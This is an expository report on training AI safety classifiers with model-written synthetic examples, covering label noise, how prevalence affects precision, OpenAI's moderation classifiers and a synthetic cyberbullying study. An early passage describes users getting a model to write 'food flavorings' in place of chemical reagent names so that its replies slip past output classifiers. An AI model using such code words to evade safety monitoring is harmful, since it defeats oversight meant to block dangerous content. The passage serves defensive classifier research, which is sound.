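# Synthetic Training Data from Generative Models for Safety Classifiers

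## Safety classifiers, their errors and model-written training examples

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores text or images for violations of a content policy, the written rules on what an AI service may receive or produce. Companies use these classifiers to check the prompts and outputs of chatbots and image generators, and they block, log or send for review whatever scores too high. A classifier learns from labelled examples, some harmful and some harmless. Harmful examples are hard to obtain, so many developers use a generative model to produce them. This report calls that model the generator and its products synthetic examples. The screened model is the one whose prompts or outputs the classifier checks in use. Sometimes the generator and the screened model are closely related, or are the same model.

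A safety classifier can read the user's prompt before the model responds, the model's output, or the whole exchange. Attackers exploit what a classifier misses when it reads only the prompt or only the output. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes users who had a model write "food flavorings" in place of the names of chemical reagents, so that the reply looked harmless unless it was read alongside the prompt. Anthropic replaced its separate prompt and output classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. In tests with human attackers, this change cut successful attacks by more than half but required 50% more compute.

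A classifier's position also determines which training examples it needs. A prompt classifier needs examples of harmful requests, while an output classifier needs examples of harmful answers, which a well-behaved model seldom gives.

Harmful content makes up a tiny part of production traffic, which is what real users send to a deployed system and receive from it. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found self-harm in 0.04% of the prompts sampled at OpenAI. At that rate, a team would have to read about 2.5 million randomly drawn prompts to collect 1,000 examples. Public datasets only partly make up for this shortage, because they follow different policies and consist largely of short posts, while production prompts are long. This kind of difference between a classifier's training data and the data it is used on is called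 distribution shift, and synthetic examples can introduce it too.

### From policy to trained classifier

A synthetic set begins with the policy, because a generator can only write examples of what somebody has described to it. If the description is as broad as "a request about weapons", the generator produces only a few stock requests. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the company Astroware AI describes a prompt classifier whose policy it cut into 2,940 subcategories. The entry for arson lists words that arsonists share with other people ("accelerant", "ignition point") and the legitimate uses that a classifier is most likely to confuse with arson, such as fire investigation.

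The next step is to turn the policy into prompts for the generator. For self-harm, Markov and colleagues used a form with blanks for the kind of injury, the narrator, the time of the event, the type of text, the writing level and one word that had to appear. They filled the blanks at random to vary the texts. The form also banned the phrase "self-harm", which makes it harder for a classifier to rely on that phrase. Forms like this still tend to produce tidy, explicit prose that few real users would write. Astroware addresses this by giving its generator a real prompt with each instruction, so that the synthetic example copies the real prompt's length and tone.

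Models trained for safety rarely produce unsafe answers, so the Qwen team used base models, which have not had that training, to generate the unsafe responses in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). For variety, *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) uses 74 open models as generators.

Many pipelines generate examples in pairs, each made up of a harmful example and a hard negative, which is a harmless example that closely resembles it. What the classifier learns depends on what the two have in common. The Qwen team pairs "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", which stops the classifier from treating "make" as a sign of danger but not from treating "bomb" as one. Astroware keeps the dangerous vocabulary in both examples and changes only the purpose, so it pairs a request for help with arson with a question about how investigators detect an accelerant. Only the second kind of pair teaches a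 classifier to allow harmless questions that contain dangerous words.

Every example needs a label, which can come from the prompt, a person or another model. Using the prompt takes the least work, because the developer asks for harmful texts and labels every output harmful. The label is wrong whenever the generator returns a refusal, a toned-down text or one that doesn't match the request.

Human reviewers will catch most of that, but they are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes too. Markov and colleagues periodically split their labelled data in two, trained a model on each half and used it to flag suspicious labels in the other. Auditors checked a sample of the flagged labels, and if more than 30% of the sample was wrong, the whole batch went back for relabelling.

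Labels from another model are cheap and quick to produce. The Qwen team had several Qwen models vote on each item, using a small set of human labels as a reference. The votes reached an F1 score above 0.9 against human labels. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which the next subsection defines.) That is good agreement, but a set of more than a million examples could still include many wrong labels, so the team added another round of relabelling to reduce them.

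Some pipelines combine these sources. In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) draw the label at random before the generator writes an example, then have one model argue for that label to a panel of model judges. The example enters the set only if all the judges come to agree with the label. Otherwise the generator rewrites it using their objections, and the pipeline drops it after a fixed number of failures. In one case, the rule concerned customers who repeat the same message three times, and the generator had to write a customer who does not break it. The customer it wrote asks whether adding bets raises a payout, then whether adding bets lowers it, then whether removing bets lowers it. A judge took these for one question in three wordings. The rewrite dropped the second question and added an unrelated one at the end about cashing out early, which made the label clearly correct but the example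 easier. The panel also cannot catch an error that all its members share.

Filtering removes empty or garbled texts, duplicates and refusals, which don't belong in the data whatever their label. Astroware found that a model asked to translate prompts had refused in Swahili, and that an English keyword filter had missed the refusal, which entered the data as a harmless example. The company now compares the meaning of each translation with a set of standard refusals.

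The developer mixes the remaining examples with other data, human or synthetic, in proportions that affect the classifier's behaviour. When the Qwen team doubled the ratio of safe to unsafe examples from an even balance, its model reclassified some borderline items from unsafe to safe. In Astroware's set, 35% of the examples are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a particular rule, and 17% are everyday requests. The last two groups target different false alarms, since a classifier that has learned to allow the fire investigator's request may still flag an ordinary request in an odd format. Astroware also keeps both members of a pair, with all their variants and translations, on the same side of the split between training and test data. If a harmful prompt were in the training data and its counterpart in the test data, a good score might show only that the classifier recognised the topic.

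Developers usually train the classifier by fine-tuning an existing language model on the mix until it gives each item a score that can be read roughly as a probability of harm. They then pick a threshold, and the classifier flags any item that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones.

### Error measures and the effect of prevalence

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Unlike the other two, precision depends on prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful. The formula, which *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies to detectors of AI-made images, is:

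precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier has 95% recall. The harmful share is one in 10,000, the same rate that OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives for messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The table shows precision at two false-positive rates, and then at the first of those rates on a test set of a million items, half of them harmful.

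| Data | False-positive rate | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful in a million | 0.5% | 95 | about 5,000 | about 2% |
| 100 harmful in a million | 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | about 16% |
| Half harmful | 0.5% | 475,000 | 2,500 | above 99% |

The first and last rows describe the same classifier at the same threshold. A developer who sees 99% precision on a balanced test set has learned almost nothing about precision on real traffic. Better recall doesn't help much. If the classifier in the first row caught all 100 harmful exchanges, its precision would still be about 2%. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold multiplies precision by more than eight.

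The two false-positive rates are realistic. Anthropic reported 0.38% extra refusals of harmless queries for its first generation of classifiers and a 0.05% refusal rate for a later system. The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the second figure as a share of all production traffic, but harmful exchanges are so rare that this is nearly the same as a false-positive rate.

The effect of low precision depends on what happens after the classifier flags an exchange. If a flag triggers a refusal, the false-positive rate is what affects users, and wrongly refusing one request in 200 may or may not be tolerable. If it triggers human review, reviewers read 5,000 harmless exchanges to find 95 harmful ones. Flagged items can also go to a second classifier that uses more compute, as at Anthropic. About 2% of the items the second classifier sees are harmful, instead of 0.01%, which makes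 high precision much easier to achieve, provided that it does not repeat the first one's mistakes.

Accuracy, the share of all items that a classifier gets right, is useless at these rates because a classifier that never flags anything would be 99.99% accurate. Researchers who want one number for all thresholds use AUC or AUPRC. AUC is the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on prevalence because neither recall nor false-positive rate does. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example of a detector whose precision drops from 47.6% to 8.3% when the share of attacks falls from 1% to 0.1%, while its AUC stays the same.

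AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and it does change with prevalence. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), cited in *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), set out this contrast. Random scores give an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence, so a value of 0.5 is about chance level on a balanced set but far above chance for a category that makes up one in 10,000 items. Two AUPRC figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same mix of data.

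Both summaries average over thresholds that nobody would use. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that deployment often requires a false-positive rate below 1%, and gives an example of an overall measure hiding poor performance at low rates. Letting models reason before answering improved accuracy in safety detection, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, one fine-tuned safety classifier had a recall of 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

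### What wrong labels do to a classifier

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in the training data, and its effect depends as much on which labels are wrong as on how many. The mildest kind flips every label with the same probability, below one half. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that better classifiers still outperform worse ones, on average, on data with this kind of noise, and that the main drawback is needing more training examples.

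Synthetic data seldom errs so evenly. A generator that writes tame texts when asked for harmful ones fills the set with harmless examples labelled harmful, and far fewer mistakes may run the other way. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), analyse this situation, in which harmless and harmful examples each have their own error rate. Say that 20% of harmless examples carry the label "harmful" and 5% of harmful ones carry the label "harmless". Take a text whose true probability of being harmful is *p*. The probability that its label reads "harmful" is

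0.95*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) = 0.20 + 0.75*p*

A flexible enough classifier with enough data will learn this number as its score, because it learns only from the labels. Even a text that is certainly harmless now scores 0.20. A threshold of 0.5 now corresponds to *p* = (0.5 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.40, so the classifier also flags texts with *p* between 0.40 and 0.50. Catching the harmful texts in this range raises recall, but precision falls because most texts in the range are harmless, while most texts with *p* above 0.50 are harmful.

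The label errors don't change how texts are ranked, because the score rises linearly with *p*. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove that a developer can therefore optimise AUC on noisy labels without knowing the error rates. Setting the threshold correctly does require the error rates, or a small set of clean labels to tune on. In the example, the threshold should be 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575.

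Noise in the test labels also distorts the measurement. A formula from Menon and colleagues implies that a classifier with a true AUC of 0.95 would show only about 0.85 on a balanced test set with the error rates above. Astroware reviewed the harmful prompts that its classifier seemed to miss on public benchmarks and judged most of them to be wrongly labelled. A developer has an interest in reaching that conclusion, but wrong labels could account for most of the apparent misses of any classifier that makes few errors.

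All of this assumes that the error rate is the same for every harmless text and the same for every harmful one. Much of the early theory made that assumption or a stronger one, and *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the analysis to errors that depend on an example's content. Such errors matter when models do the labelling. Diochnos points out that a previously trained model can be biased on part of the data and give wrong labels there more than half the time.

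Suppose that a labelling model labels 60% of harmless crime fiction as harmful and errs at the earlier rates on everything else. A crime story with *p* = 0.3 then gets a score of 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.60 × 0.7, or about 0.71, while an ordinary request with *p* = 0.6 gets 0.65. The story ranks above the request although it is half as likely to be harmful, so any threshold that flags the request also flags the story. More data from the same labeller would only train the classifier to reproduce the mistake more exactly. Finding the mistake requires checking crime fiction separately, against labels from a source that does not share the bias.

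## OpenAI's text moderation model: synthetic examples added to human-labelled data

In 2022 OpenAI opened its Moderation endpoint, a free service that scores texts for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. The launch post, *New and improved content moderation tooling*, accompanied the paper by Markov and colleagues whose self-harm prompts the previous section described. The system is dated, since GPT-3 wrote its synthetic examples and OpenAI has replaced the classifier, but the paper covers four uses of synthetic examples in one system, including one that made the classifier worse.

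The classifier was a small GPT model with eight outputs. Five scored the main categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three scored sexual content involving minors, hate that threatens violence, and graphic violence. The policy also defined harmless content that resembles some categories, such as a neutral mention of a social group or a hateful remark that someone quotes to comment on it.

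### Text for empty categories

The team struggled to find any public data for self-harm and graphic violence. Without examples, they could not train a first classifier or the annotators who would label data for later ones. So they had GPT-3 write texts from instructions alone (zero-shot prompting) and labelled the results as a starting set.

Some subcategories still had almost no examples after several rounds of collection from production traffic. For these, the team used few-shot prompting, in which they put existing harmful examples into the prompt and had GPT-3 write more. This bases the new texts on real ones, but it can also exaggerate the quirks of a small sample. If most of the threats in a prompt target one group, most of the new threats probably will too. People therefore labelled the texts and checked them for bias. Markov and colleagues report a "nontrivial" improvement from this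 set but give no figure.

### The same insult for a group and an object

OpenAI also used synthetic examples to correct a fault the classifier had learned from its training data. An early version scored the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The team saw how this can happen with a similar phrase, "all immigrants". Of the 21 training examples that contained it, 17 were hateful, so the phrase alone predicted the label in most cases.

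The team looked for such faults with a program that deleted words from a training example until its score fell below 0.8. On average this cut an example from 722 characters to 16, and the remaining text indicated what the score had depended on. In about 97% of cases this was an unsafe word or phrase, as it should be. The rest included full stops and long passages that the model seemed to have memorised. Staff who tried to fool the classifier by hand found that it gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because much of its hate data came from tweets. It also gave high scores to texts containing the word "black", although "I hate black cats!" is not hate speech.

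The remedy was a set of 69,000 curated examples built from contrastive templates. A template such as "[subject] is selfish" produces a hateful example when the subject is a social group and a harmless one when it is an object, such as "black blanket". A classifier that treats either "selfish" or "black" as a sign of hate will mislabel the sentence about the blanket. It has to consider the insult and its target together to label both sentences correctly, and Markov and colleagues explain the improvement this way.

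The table sets out the four combinations that a classifier has to tell apart.

| Subject | With an insult | Without an insult |
|---|---|---|
| Social group | Hateful | Harmless |
| Object | Harmless | Harmless |

The template quoted above supplies only the middle column. In that column the subject alone determines the label, so a classifier trained on nothing else could learn to label any mention of a group as hateful, which was the original fault. The classifier also needs training sentences that name a group without insulting it. Annotators could label those under the policy's category for neutral mentions, and Anthropic later had its own model write examples for harmless categories.

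The templates reduced the bias, but the classifier could still give higher hate scores to texts containing "gay" and higher sexual scores to texts containing "her". An outside audit found related problems in a later version. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services on four public datasets between March and August 2024, shortly before OpenAI replaced its model. OpenAI's was among the better ones, but it flagged 41% of the harmless posts in a set of short posts with explicit hate speech, and it missed 53% of the hateful posts in a set built around stereotypes and implied insults. Templates with an open insult can't do much to help the classifier catch implicit hate, which often contains neither an insulting word nor the name of a group.

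### Gains on production traffic

Markov and colleagues trained classifiers on three sets of data and tested them on samples of production traffic. The first set held about 90,000 public examples, from academic datasets and from web pages that OpenAI's annotators had labelled. The second added the 69,000 curated synthetic examples to the first, and the third added 60,000 labelled production samples to the second. The figures are AUPRC, averaged over three training runs.

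| Category | Public data | Public + synthetic | Public + synthetic + production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | .417 | .551 | .843 |
| Hate with threats | .393 | .570 | .851 |
| Harassment | .258 | .326 | .453 |
| Self-harm | .063 | .086 | .621 |
| Violence | .490 | .532 | .640 |
| Graphic violence | .165 | .093 | .443 |
| Sexual content | .698 | .726 | .943 |
| Sexual content involving minors | .592 | .779 | .911 |

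Comparing the first two columns isolates the effect of the synthetic examples fairly well, because the only other change was the size of the training set. The two hate categories gained .134 and .177. Self-harm hardly changed and graphic violence got worse, which is plausible for a set that was mostly about who is being insulted. The large gain for sexual content involving minors is harder to explain. Either the curated set contained more than insult templates or the measurement is noisy.

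The drop from .165 to .093 could well be noise. The validation set that the paper describes had about 5,500 samples. In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, 0.09% of items concerned self-harm and 0.25% were graphic violence, so a random 5,500 would contain about 5 self-harm items and 14 graphic violence items. Even if the team had enriched the set several times over, a handful of items could account for the drop. Averaging over three training runs does not reduce this noise, because all three are tested on the same items.

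Real data added .292 for hate and .535 for self-harm, far more than synthetic data did. The comparison favours real data, though, because the production samples came from the same source as the test samples, with the same lengths, formats and topics, whereas the synthetic examples targeted one weakness. The team also did not report a classifier trained on public and production data without the synthetic set, so it is unknown whether the templates still helped once 60,000 real samples were added. They might have become redundant, or they might have kept preventing false alarms about particular groups, which an average over all hate would barely show.

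Another experiment suggests that some of the gain on hate came from compensating for differences between public and production text. The team trained a second version of each classifier using 100,000 unlabelled production samples and domain adaptation, a method that trains a model to represent text from two sources in the same way. With domain adaptation, public data alone gave .491 for hate, and adding the synthetic examples lowered this slightly, to .476. For self-harm, domain adaptation raised the public-data result from .063 to .281, a much larger gain than the synthetic examples had brought. A developer who has traffic but no labels may therefore gain more from the traffic than from templates, at least on this measure.

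### The bulk set that made things worse

The synthetic examples described so far were either labelled by people or built from templates that determined the label. The team also had GPT-3 write twice as many examples as the whole labelled training set contained, and labelled them according to their prompts. They counted a zero-shot text as harmful if the prompt had asked for harmful text, and a few-shot text as harmful if all the examples in its prompt were harmful. Training on this mixture made the classifier worse, but Markov and colleagues do not state by how much.

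OpenAI's team had expected otherwise, because two 2021 studies, by Wang and colleagues and by Schick and Schütze, had reported good results with generated data. The team explained that such studies usually start with few labels or none, whereas OpenAI already had a large, carefully checked set. They suspected that noise in the new labels made the model learn less efficiently.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose 20% of the generated labels are wrong. A developer with 50 labelled examples who adds 10,000 generated ones gains about 8,000 correct labels and risks little. A developer with 100,000 labelled examples, 3% of them mislabelled, who adds 200,000 generated ones raises the error rate to about 14%, and most of the new correct labels add little to what the classifier has already learned. If the errors are mostly harmless texts labelled harmful, they also raise the scores of harmless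 text, as the calculation in the previous section showed.

Label noise is one possible cause, and the synthetic text itself is another. After the addition, GPT-3 had written two thirds of the training examples, so the classifier trained mostly on text unlike the traffic it would screen. To separate the two causes, the team would have had to train again on the same texts with human labels. Comparing the bulk set with the successful few-shot set doesn't separate them, because the sets differed in size and purpose as well as in who decided the labels.

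### Searching production traffic

OpenAI's main source of harmful examples was active learning, in which the current classifier's scores help determine what people label next. The team drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information, and scored the sample with the classifier. Annotators then received a mix of items chosen at random, items that scored above a threshold for a category, and items that scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. Retraining on the new labels improved the classifier, which the team then used to select the next items.

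Markov and colleagues compared this active learning procedure with random sampling. Both runs started from 6,000 public examples and went through three rounds. In each round the classifier scored 500,000 production samples, and annotators labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the items picked by active learning were harmful, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. By category, the gain ranged from 10 times for sexual content involving minors to 22 times for hate with threats. The figure of 22 is imprecise because it compares roughly 40 items with 2.

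For self-harm, the harmful share rose from 0.09% to 1.85%, so annotators had to label about a twentieth as many items to find each harmful example. These examples are real messages labelled by people, which makes them better training data than any text GPT-3 wrote for the project.

Active learning, however, needs a classifier that already recognises some of the harmful content. A classifier that barely recognises self-harm can't find examples of it for annotators to label. The zero-shot texts helped here because they only had to be good enough to begin the search. The method also requires a product that people already use and customers who agree to the use of their data. It still tends to miss harmful messages that the classifier confidently scores as harmless, since these reach annotators only through the random share.

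### OpenAI's later moderation models

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduced the replacement, a classifier based on GPT-4o that accepts images as well as text and has two new categories for advice on wrongdoing. It improved on its predecessor by 42% on an internal test in 40 languages. Only about 5% of the 2022 training set had been in languages other than English. The announcement gives no source for the new training data.

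OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), a short account published almost two years later, lists de-identified real-world data, active learning, expert annotation and "targeted synthetic data generation". This broadly matches the 2022 method, and "targeted" is consistent with what the bulk set showed. The company gives no quantities, does not name the generator and reports no test without the synthetic data. As evidence for the templates, it repeats the rise from .417 to .551, which was measured on the earlier classifier.

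It does give AUPRC figures on the public test set that OpenAI released in 2022. Graphic violence rose from .606 for the old classifier to .822 for the new one, and self-harm from .807 to .841. Hate, the category the templates had targeted, fell from .797 to .790. The comparison is rough because OpenAI has presumably relabelled at least part of the set, as the new results include categories that did not exist in 2022.

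The 2024 classifier is still in service. OpenAI's current developer guide includes code for using it to score both the prompts sent to GPT-6.2 Astra and the replies. In the guide, OpenAI warns that the classifier can flag a refusal if it discusses harmful content. Newer models write differently from those available when OpenAI trained the classifier, and the company has published no error rates for their replies.

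### Classifiers that read the policy

A trained classifier learns a policy only from labelled examples, so changing the policy requires new labels and new training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that take a developer's written policy as input together with the text to be judged. The model reasons about how the policy applies and then gives its decision. A gaming forum could write a rule about cheating and enforce it the same day, without collecting or generating any example posts.

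These models also needed labels, but to learn a more general skill. OpenAI developed the approach in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts when applying a policy.

OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform the new models, and recommends such classifiers for more complex risks. It gives no figures for this, and its *Technical Report* (2025) compares the new models only with other reasoning models. On the public 2022 test set, the larger new model reached an F1 score of 82.9%, against 79.8% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. When the models had to apply several policies to each text and get every one right, the larger model succeeded in 46.3% of cases and Safety Reasoner in 52.2%. These numbers are not comparable with the AUPRC figures above.

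An outside test, *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), suggests where the approach fails. It gave models a conversation and a policy and asked for the exact set of rules that the conversation broke. With about 16 independent rules, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got the whole set right in 38.6% of cases. This measure is strict, since 38.6% would correspond to about 94% accuracy on each rule if errors on different rules were independent. The result fell to 2.0% when the policy also contained exceptions and conditions that changed how other rules applied, and to 0.2% when similar rules were rewritten in invented terminology. When asked about one rule at a time, with the relevant context already picked out, the model scored 46.5%, 42.3% and 8.0% respectively. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in working through a long policy at once, and developers can avoid some of it by paying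 for more calls. Models also wrote the test's conversations and policies, although experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they checked.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled posts from the social network Bluesky according to Bluesky's own rules. On 1,000 random posts, Llama Guard, a safety classifier trained on a fixed list of harms, had an F1 score of 0.14, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the full Bluesky policy did not close the gap. The best general model scored 0.60 with written rules and 0.59 with past decisions as examples in its prompt. Only 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the rules, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 0.14 and 0.44 is wide. Fine-tuning on one policy seems to have made Llama Guard worse at following another.

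For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers like those behind the Moderation endpoint to pick out anything that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner then examines what they flag. This saves computation, which matters because safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. But a harmful message that the small classifiers miss never reaches the more accurate Safety Reasoner, so they need high recall, and their training examples still limit the whole system.

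A model that reads policies can also label training data for a small classifier. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* describes having GPT-4 label texts according to a written policy, comparing its labels with human ones, and clarifying the policy where they differ. Once the policy is good enough, GPT-4's labels can be used to fine-tune a much smaller model. GPT-4 labels each text by its content, which removes the main weakness of the 2022 bulk set. Consistent mistakes by the labelling model remain a problem, as with the crime stories in the previous section.

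## Cyberbullying among children: synthetic messages in place of real ones

OpenAI's published comparisons all add synthetic examples to real ones, but a developer who wants to detect bullying in children's private chats may have no real messages. In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025) measured how much a classifier's performance drops when a language model labels the training messages, and how much further it drops when a model also writes them.

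Much cyberbullying among children happens on WhatsApp, where privacy rules prevent researchers from collecting chats afterwards. The law also limits access to minors' conversations, and reading them can distress annotators. For *Creating a WhatsApp Dataset to Study Pre-teen Cyberbullying*, Sprugnoli, Menini and colleagues instead had Italian students aged 12 and 13 act out conflicts on WhatsApp. Each student played a victim, a bully or a supporter of one side. Each chat started from one of four situations, such as a shy boy inviting classmates to his ballet performance.

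Kazemi and colleagues used an English version of these chats as the "real" messages in their study, with 2,192 messages from 10 conversations, labeled by experts. Children wrote the messages, but they were acting, and about 30% are harmful, presumably far more than in ordinary chats.

The synthetic messages came from three generators, GPT-4o, Grok and Llama. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, a follow-up by the same group (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026), describes how they produce such chats. The researchers give the generator one of the four situations and a cast of eleven fictional teenagers, ask for realistic bullying and allow profanity. If the generator refuses, they send the prompt again. A model then reads each whole chat and labels every message, so the labels don't simply repeat the prompt's instructions.

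The classifier was BERT, a small language model from 2018. Results from training BERT on small datasets vary from run to run, so the team averaged at least 45 runs for each setting. They tested the classifier on real messages with human labels.

### Label loss and text loss

The table gives the main results. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for harmful messages and one for harmless ones.

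| Training data | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Implied recall | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text, human labels | 81.5% | 77.0 | 62% | 10% |
| Real text, model labels | 79.1% | 73.5 | 55% | 10% |
| Llama text, model labels | 75.8% | 67.0 | 40% | 9% |
| 20% of real text, human labels | 73.7% | 67.7 | 50% | 16% |
| GPT-4o text, model labels | 70.4% | 45.2 | 4% | 1% |
| No training: always "harmless" | 69.7% | 41.1 | 0% | 0% |

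Kazemi and colleagues report accuracy and macro-F1 but not recall or precision. The last two columns are estimates from their figures. Since 30.3% of the messages are harmful,

accuracy = 0.303 × recall + 0.697 × (1 − false-positive rate)

Macro-F1 gives a second equation in the same two unknowns, and only one pair of values satisfies both. The estimates are approximate because they treat an average over many runs as if it came from one classifier.

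Accuracy falls by 5.7 points when fully synthetic data replaces real text with human labels. Replacing only the labels (second row) lowers accuracy by 2.4 points, and replacing the text as well lowers it by another 3.3. The corresponding losses in macro-F1 are 3.5 and 6.5 points. Replacing the text therefore accounts for somewhat more than half of the loss on either measure.

The text's true share of the final loss is probably larger. The Llama set behind this result was twice the size of the real one, and would probably have done worse at equal size. The subtraction also assumes that the labelling model makes as many mistakes on synthetic chats as on real ones. If generated bullying is more explicit and so easier to label, less of the loss comes from the labels and more from the text.

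Accuracy makes these differences look small. A program that calls every message harmless already scores 69.7%. The classifier trained on real data beats it by 11.8 points, and the one trained on Llama's text beats it by 6.1, about half as much. The first classifier catches an estimated 62 of every 100 harmful messages and the second about 40, with nearly the same rate of false alarms. Although the classifier trained on GPT-4o's text has an accuracy of 70.4%, it catches almost no harmful messages.

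In real chats, most of the messages flagged by even the best of these classifiers would be harmless. If 1% of messages were harmful, precision would be about 6% for the classifier trained on real data and 4% for the one trained on text generated by Llama.

### How many real messages the synthetic set replaced

Kazemi and colleagues also trained the classifier on parts of the real set. It reached 73.7% accuracy with 20% of the real data and 79.4% with 50%. If accuracy rises linearly between these two points, about 31% of the real data would match the best synthetic result of 75.8%.

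That result took 3,506 synthetic messages, about 2,630 for training and the rest for validation. The full real training set was half the size of the synthetic one, so it would have had about 1,315 messages, and 31% of that is roughly 410. Measured by accuracy, it therefore took more than six synthetic messages to match one real message.

Macro-F1 gives a lower estimate. The synthetic set scored 67.0, slightly below the 67.7 achieved with 20% of the real data, so it was worth at most about 260 real messages, or one for every ten synthetic ones. The two measures disagree because the classifier trained on 20% of the real data catches more bullying than the one trained on synthetic data but also raises more false alarms. A different threshold might bring the classifiers' results closer together, and AUC figures would show which classifier ranks messages better.

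Both estimates favour the synthetic data because 75.8% is the best result from several generators and set sizes, and a team without real messages could not have known which combination to choose. But the test also favours the real data, because the real training messages and the test messages come from the same 10 chats. The set sizes suggest that the researchers split the data by message rather than by chat, in which case messages from one quarrel could appear in both the training and test sets. The generators had the four situations to work from, but not the children's names, jokes or turns of phrase. Testing on chats from another school would probably narrow the gap, though by how much is unknown.

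### Scores above 90% on synthetic validation data

During training, developers check a classifier on a validation set, which is separate from the training examples. When this set was also synthetic, the study's classifiers scored above 90%, but no classifier trained on synthetic text scored above 75.8% on real messages.

A high score of this kind shows that the classifier can separate one generator's messages into harmful and harmless, as labelled by the labelling model. If the generated bullies always use the same few insults, the classifier can score well by learning just those insults. A team with only synthetic data would see the 90% score and might release a classifier that misses most real bullying. It might also use the synthetic score to choose between generators, which would favour the one with the most predictable text.

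Even a small set of real test messages would prevent this mistake. *PersonaHate* (2026), a pipeline that has a language model write hate speech in the voices of different personas, trains classifiers on its synthetic data but evaluates them on outside benchmarks written by people. The classifiers do well across several such benchmarks, but *PersonaHate* still presents its data as no replacement for human-written ones.

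### Tame bullies and excessive ones

The follow-up study offers an explanation for why Llama's text worked best. Kazemi and colleagues compared the 10 role-played chats with 40 synthetic chats from each generator, and had three experts judge short excerpts without knowing where they came from.

By majority vote, the experts found bullying in every excerpt from the children, Grok and Llama, but in only two thirds of those from GPT-4o, although the prompt had asked for bullying. This fits the result for GPT-4o above. Correct labels don't help much if the set contains few clear cases, and a classifier trained on such a set learns to label nearly everything harmless. Grok's bullies swore too much. Profanity made up 37.6% of their words, compared with 8.7% for the children playing bullies and 8.9% for Llama's bullies. A classifier trained on Grok's chats may learn to associate bullying with far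 more swearing than real bullies use.

Llama matched the children's overall level of hostility most closely, and the experts rated its chats almost as realistic as the real ones (4.36 versus 4.38 out of 5). But its mix of bullying types was the furthest from the real one, with too many sexist insults and insults about relatives, and too little defamation, body-shaming and encouragement of others to join in. Matching the level of hostility seems to have mattered more here than matching the mix, though three generators are too few to be sure.

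Llama's bullies also joked less than half as often as the children playing bullies, 13% of whose messages were humorous. These gaps could explain the low recall, since a classifier trained on few cruel jokes or false rumours will probably miss many of them. The expert ratings did not reveal the gaps. Individual chats can seem plausible even when the set as a whole lacks much of what children do to each other.

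### Subjective tasks

Whether a message is bullying is partly a matter of judgement, and earlier work suggests that this makes real text harder to replace with synthetic text. *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared classifiers trained on real texts with classifiers trained on the same number of texts written by GPT-3.5, across ten tasks and with both zero-shot and few-shot prompting. Crowd workers ranked the tasks by how subjective they are, and the team measured how much other workers agreed when labelling samples.

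The table shows macro-F1 for BERT on five of the tasks. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Task | Agreement | Real text | Zero-shot text | Few-shot text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.51 | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Spam messages | 0.27 | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Irony in tweets | 0.03 | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 0.01 | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
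| Humour | 0.06 | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

When the generator is given no examples, classifiers trained on synthetic text score a few points lower than those trained on real text on news and spam, but around 40 points lower on sarcasm and humour. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to subjectivity, and they found that the synthetic texts were also less varied on the more subjective tasks.

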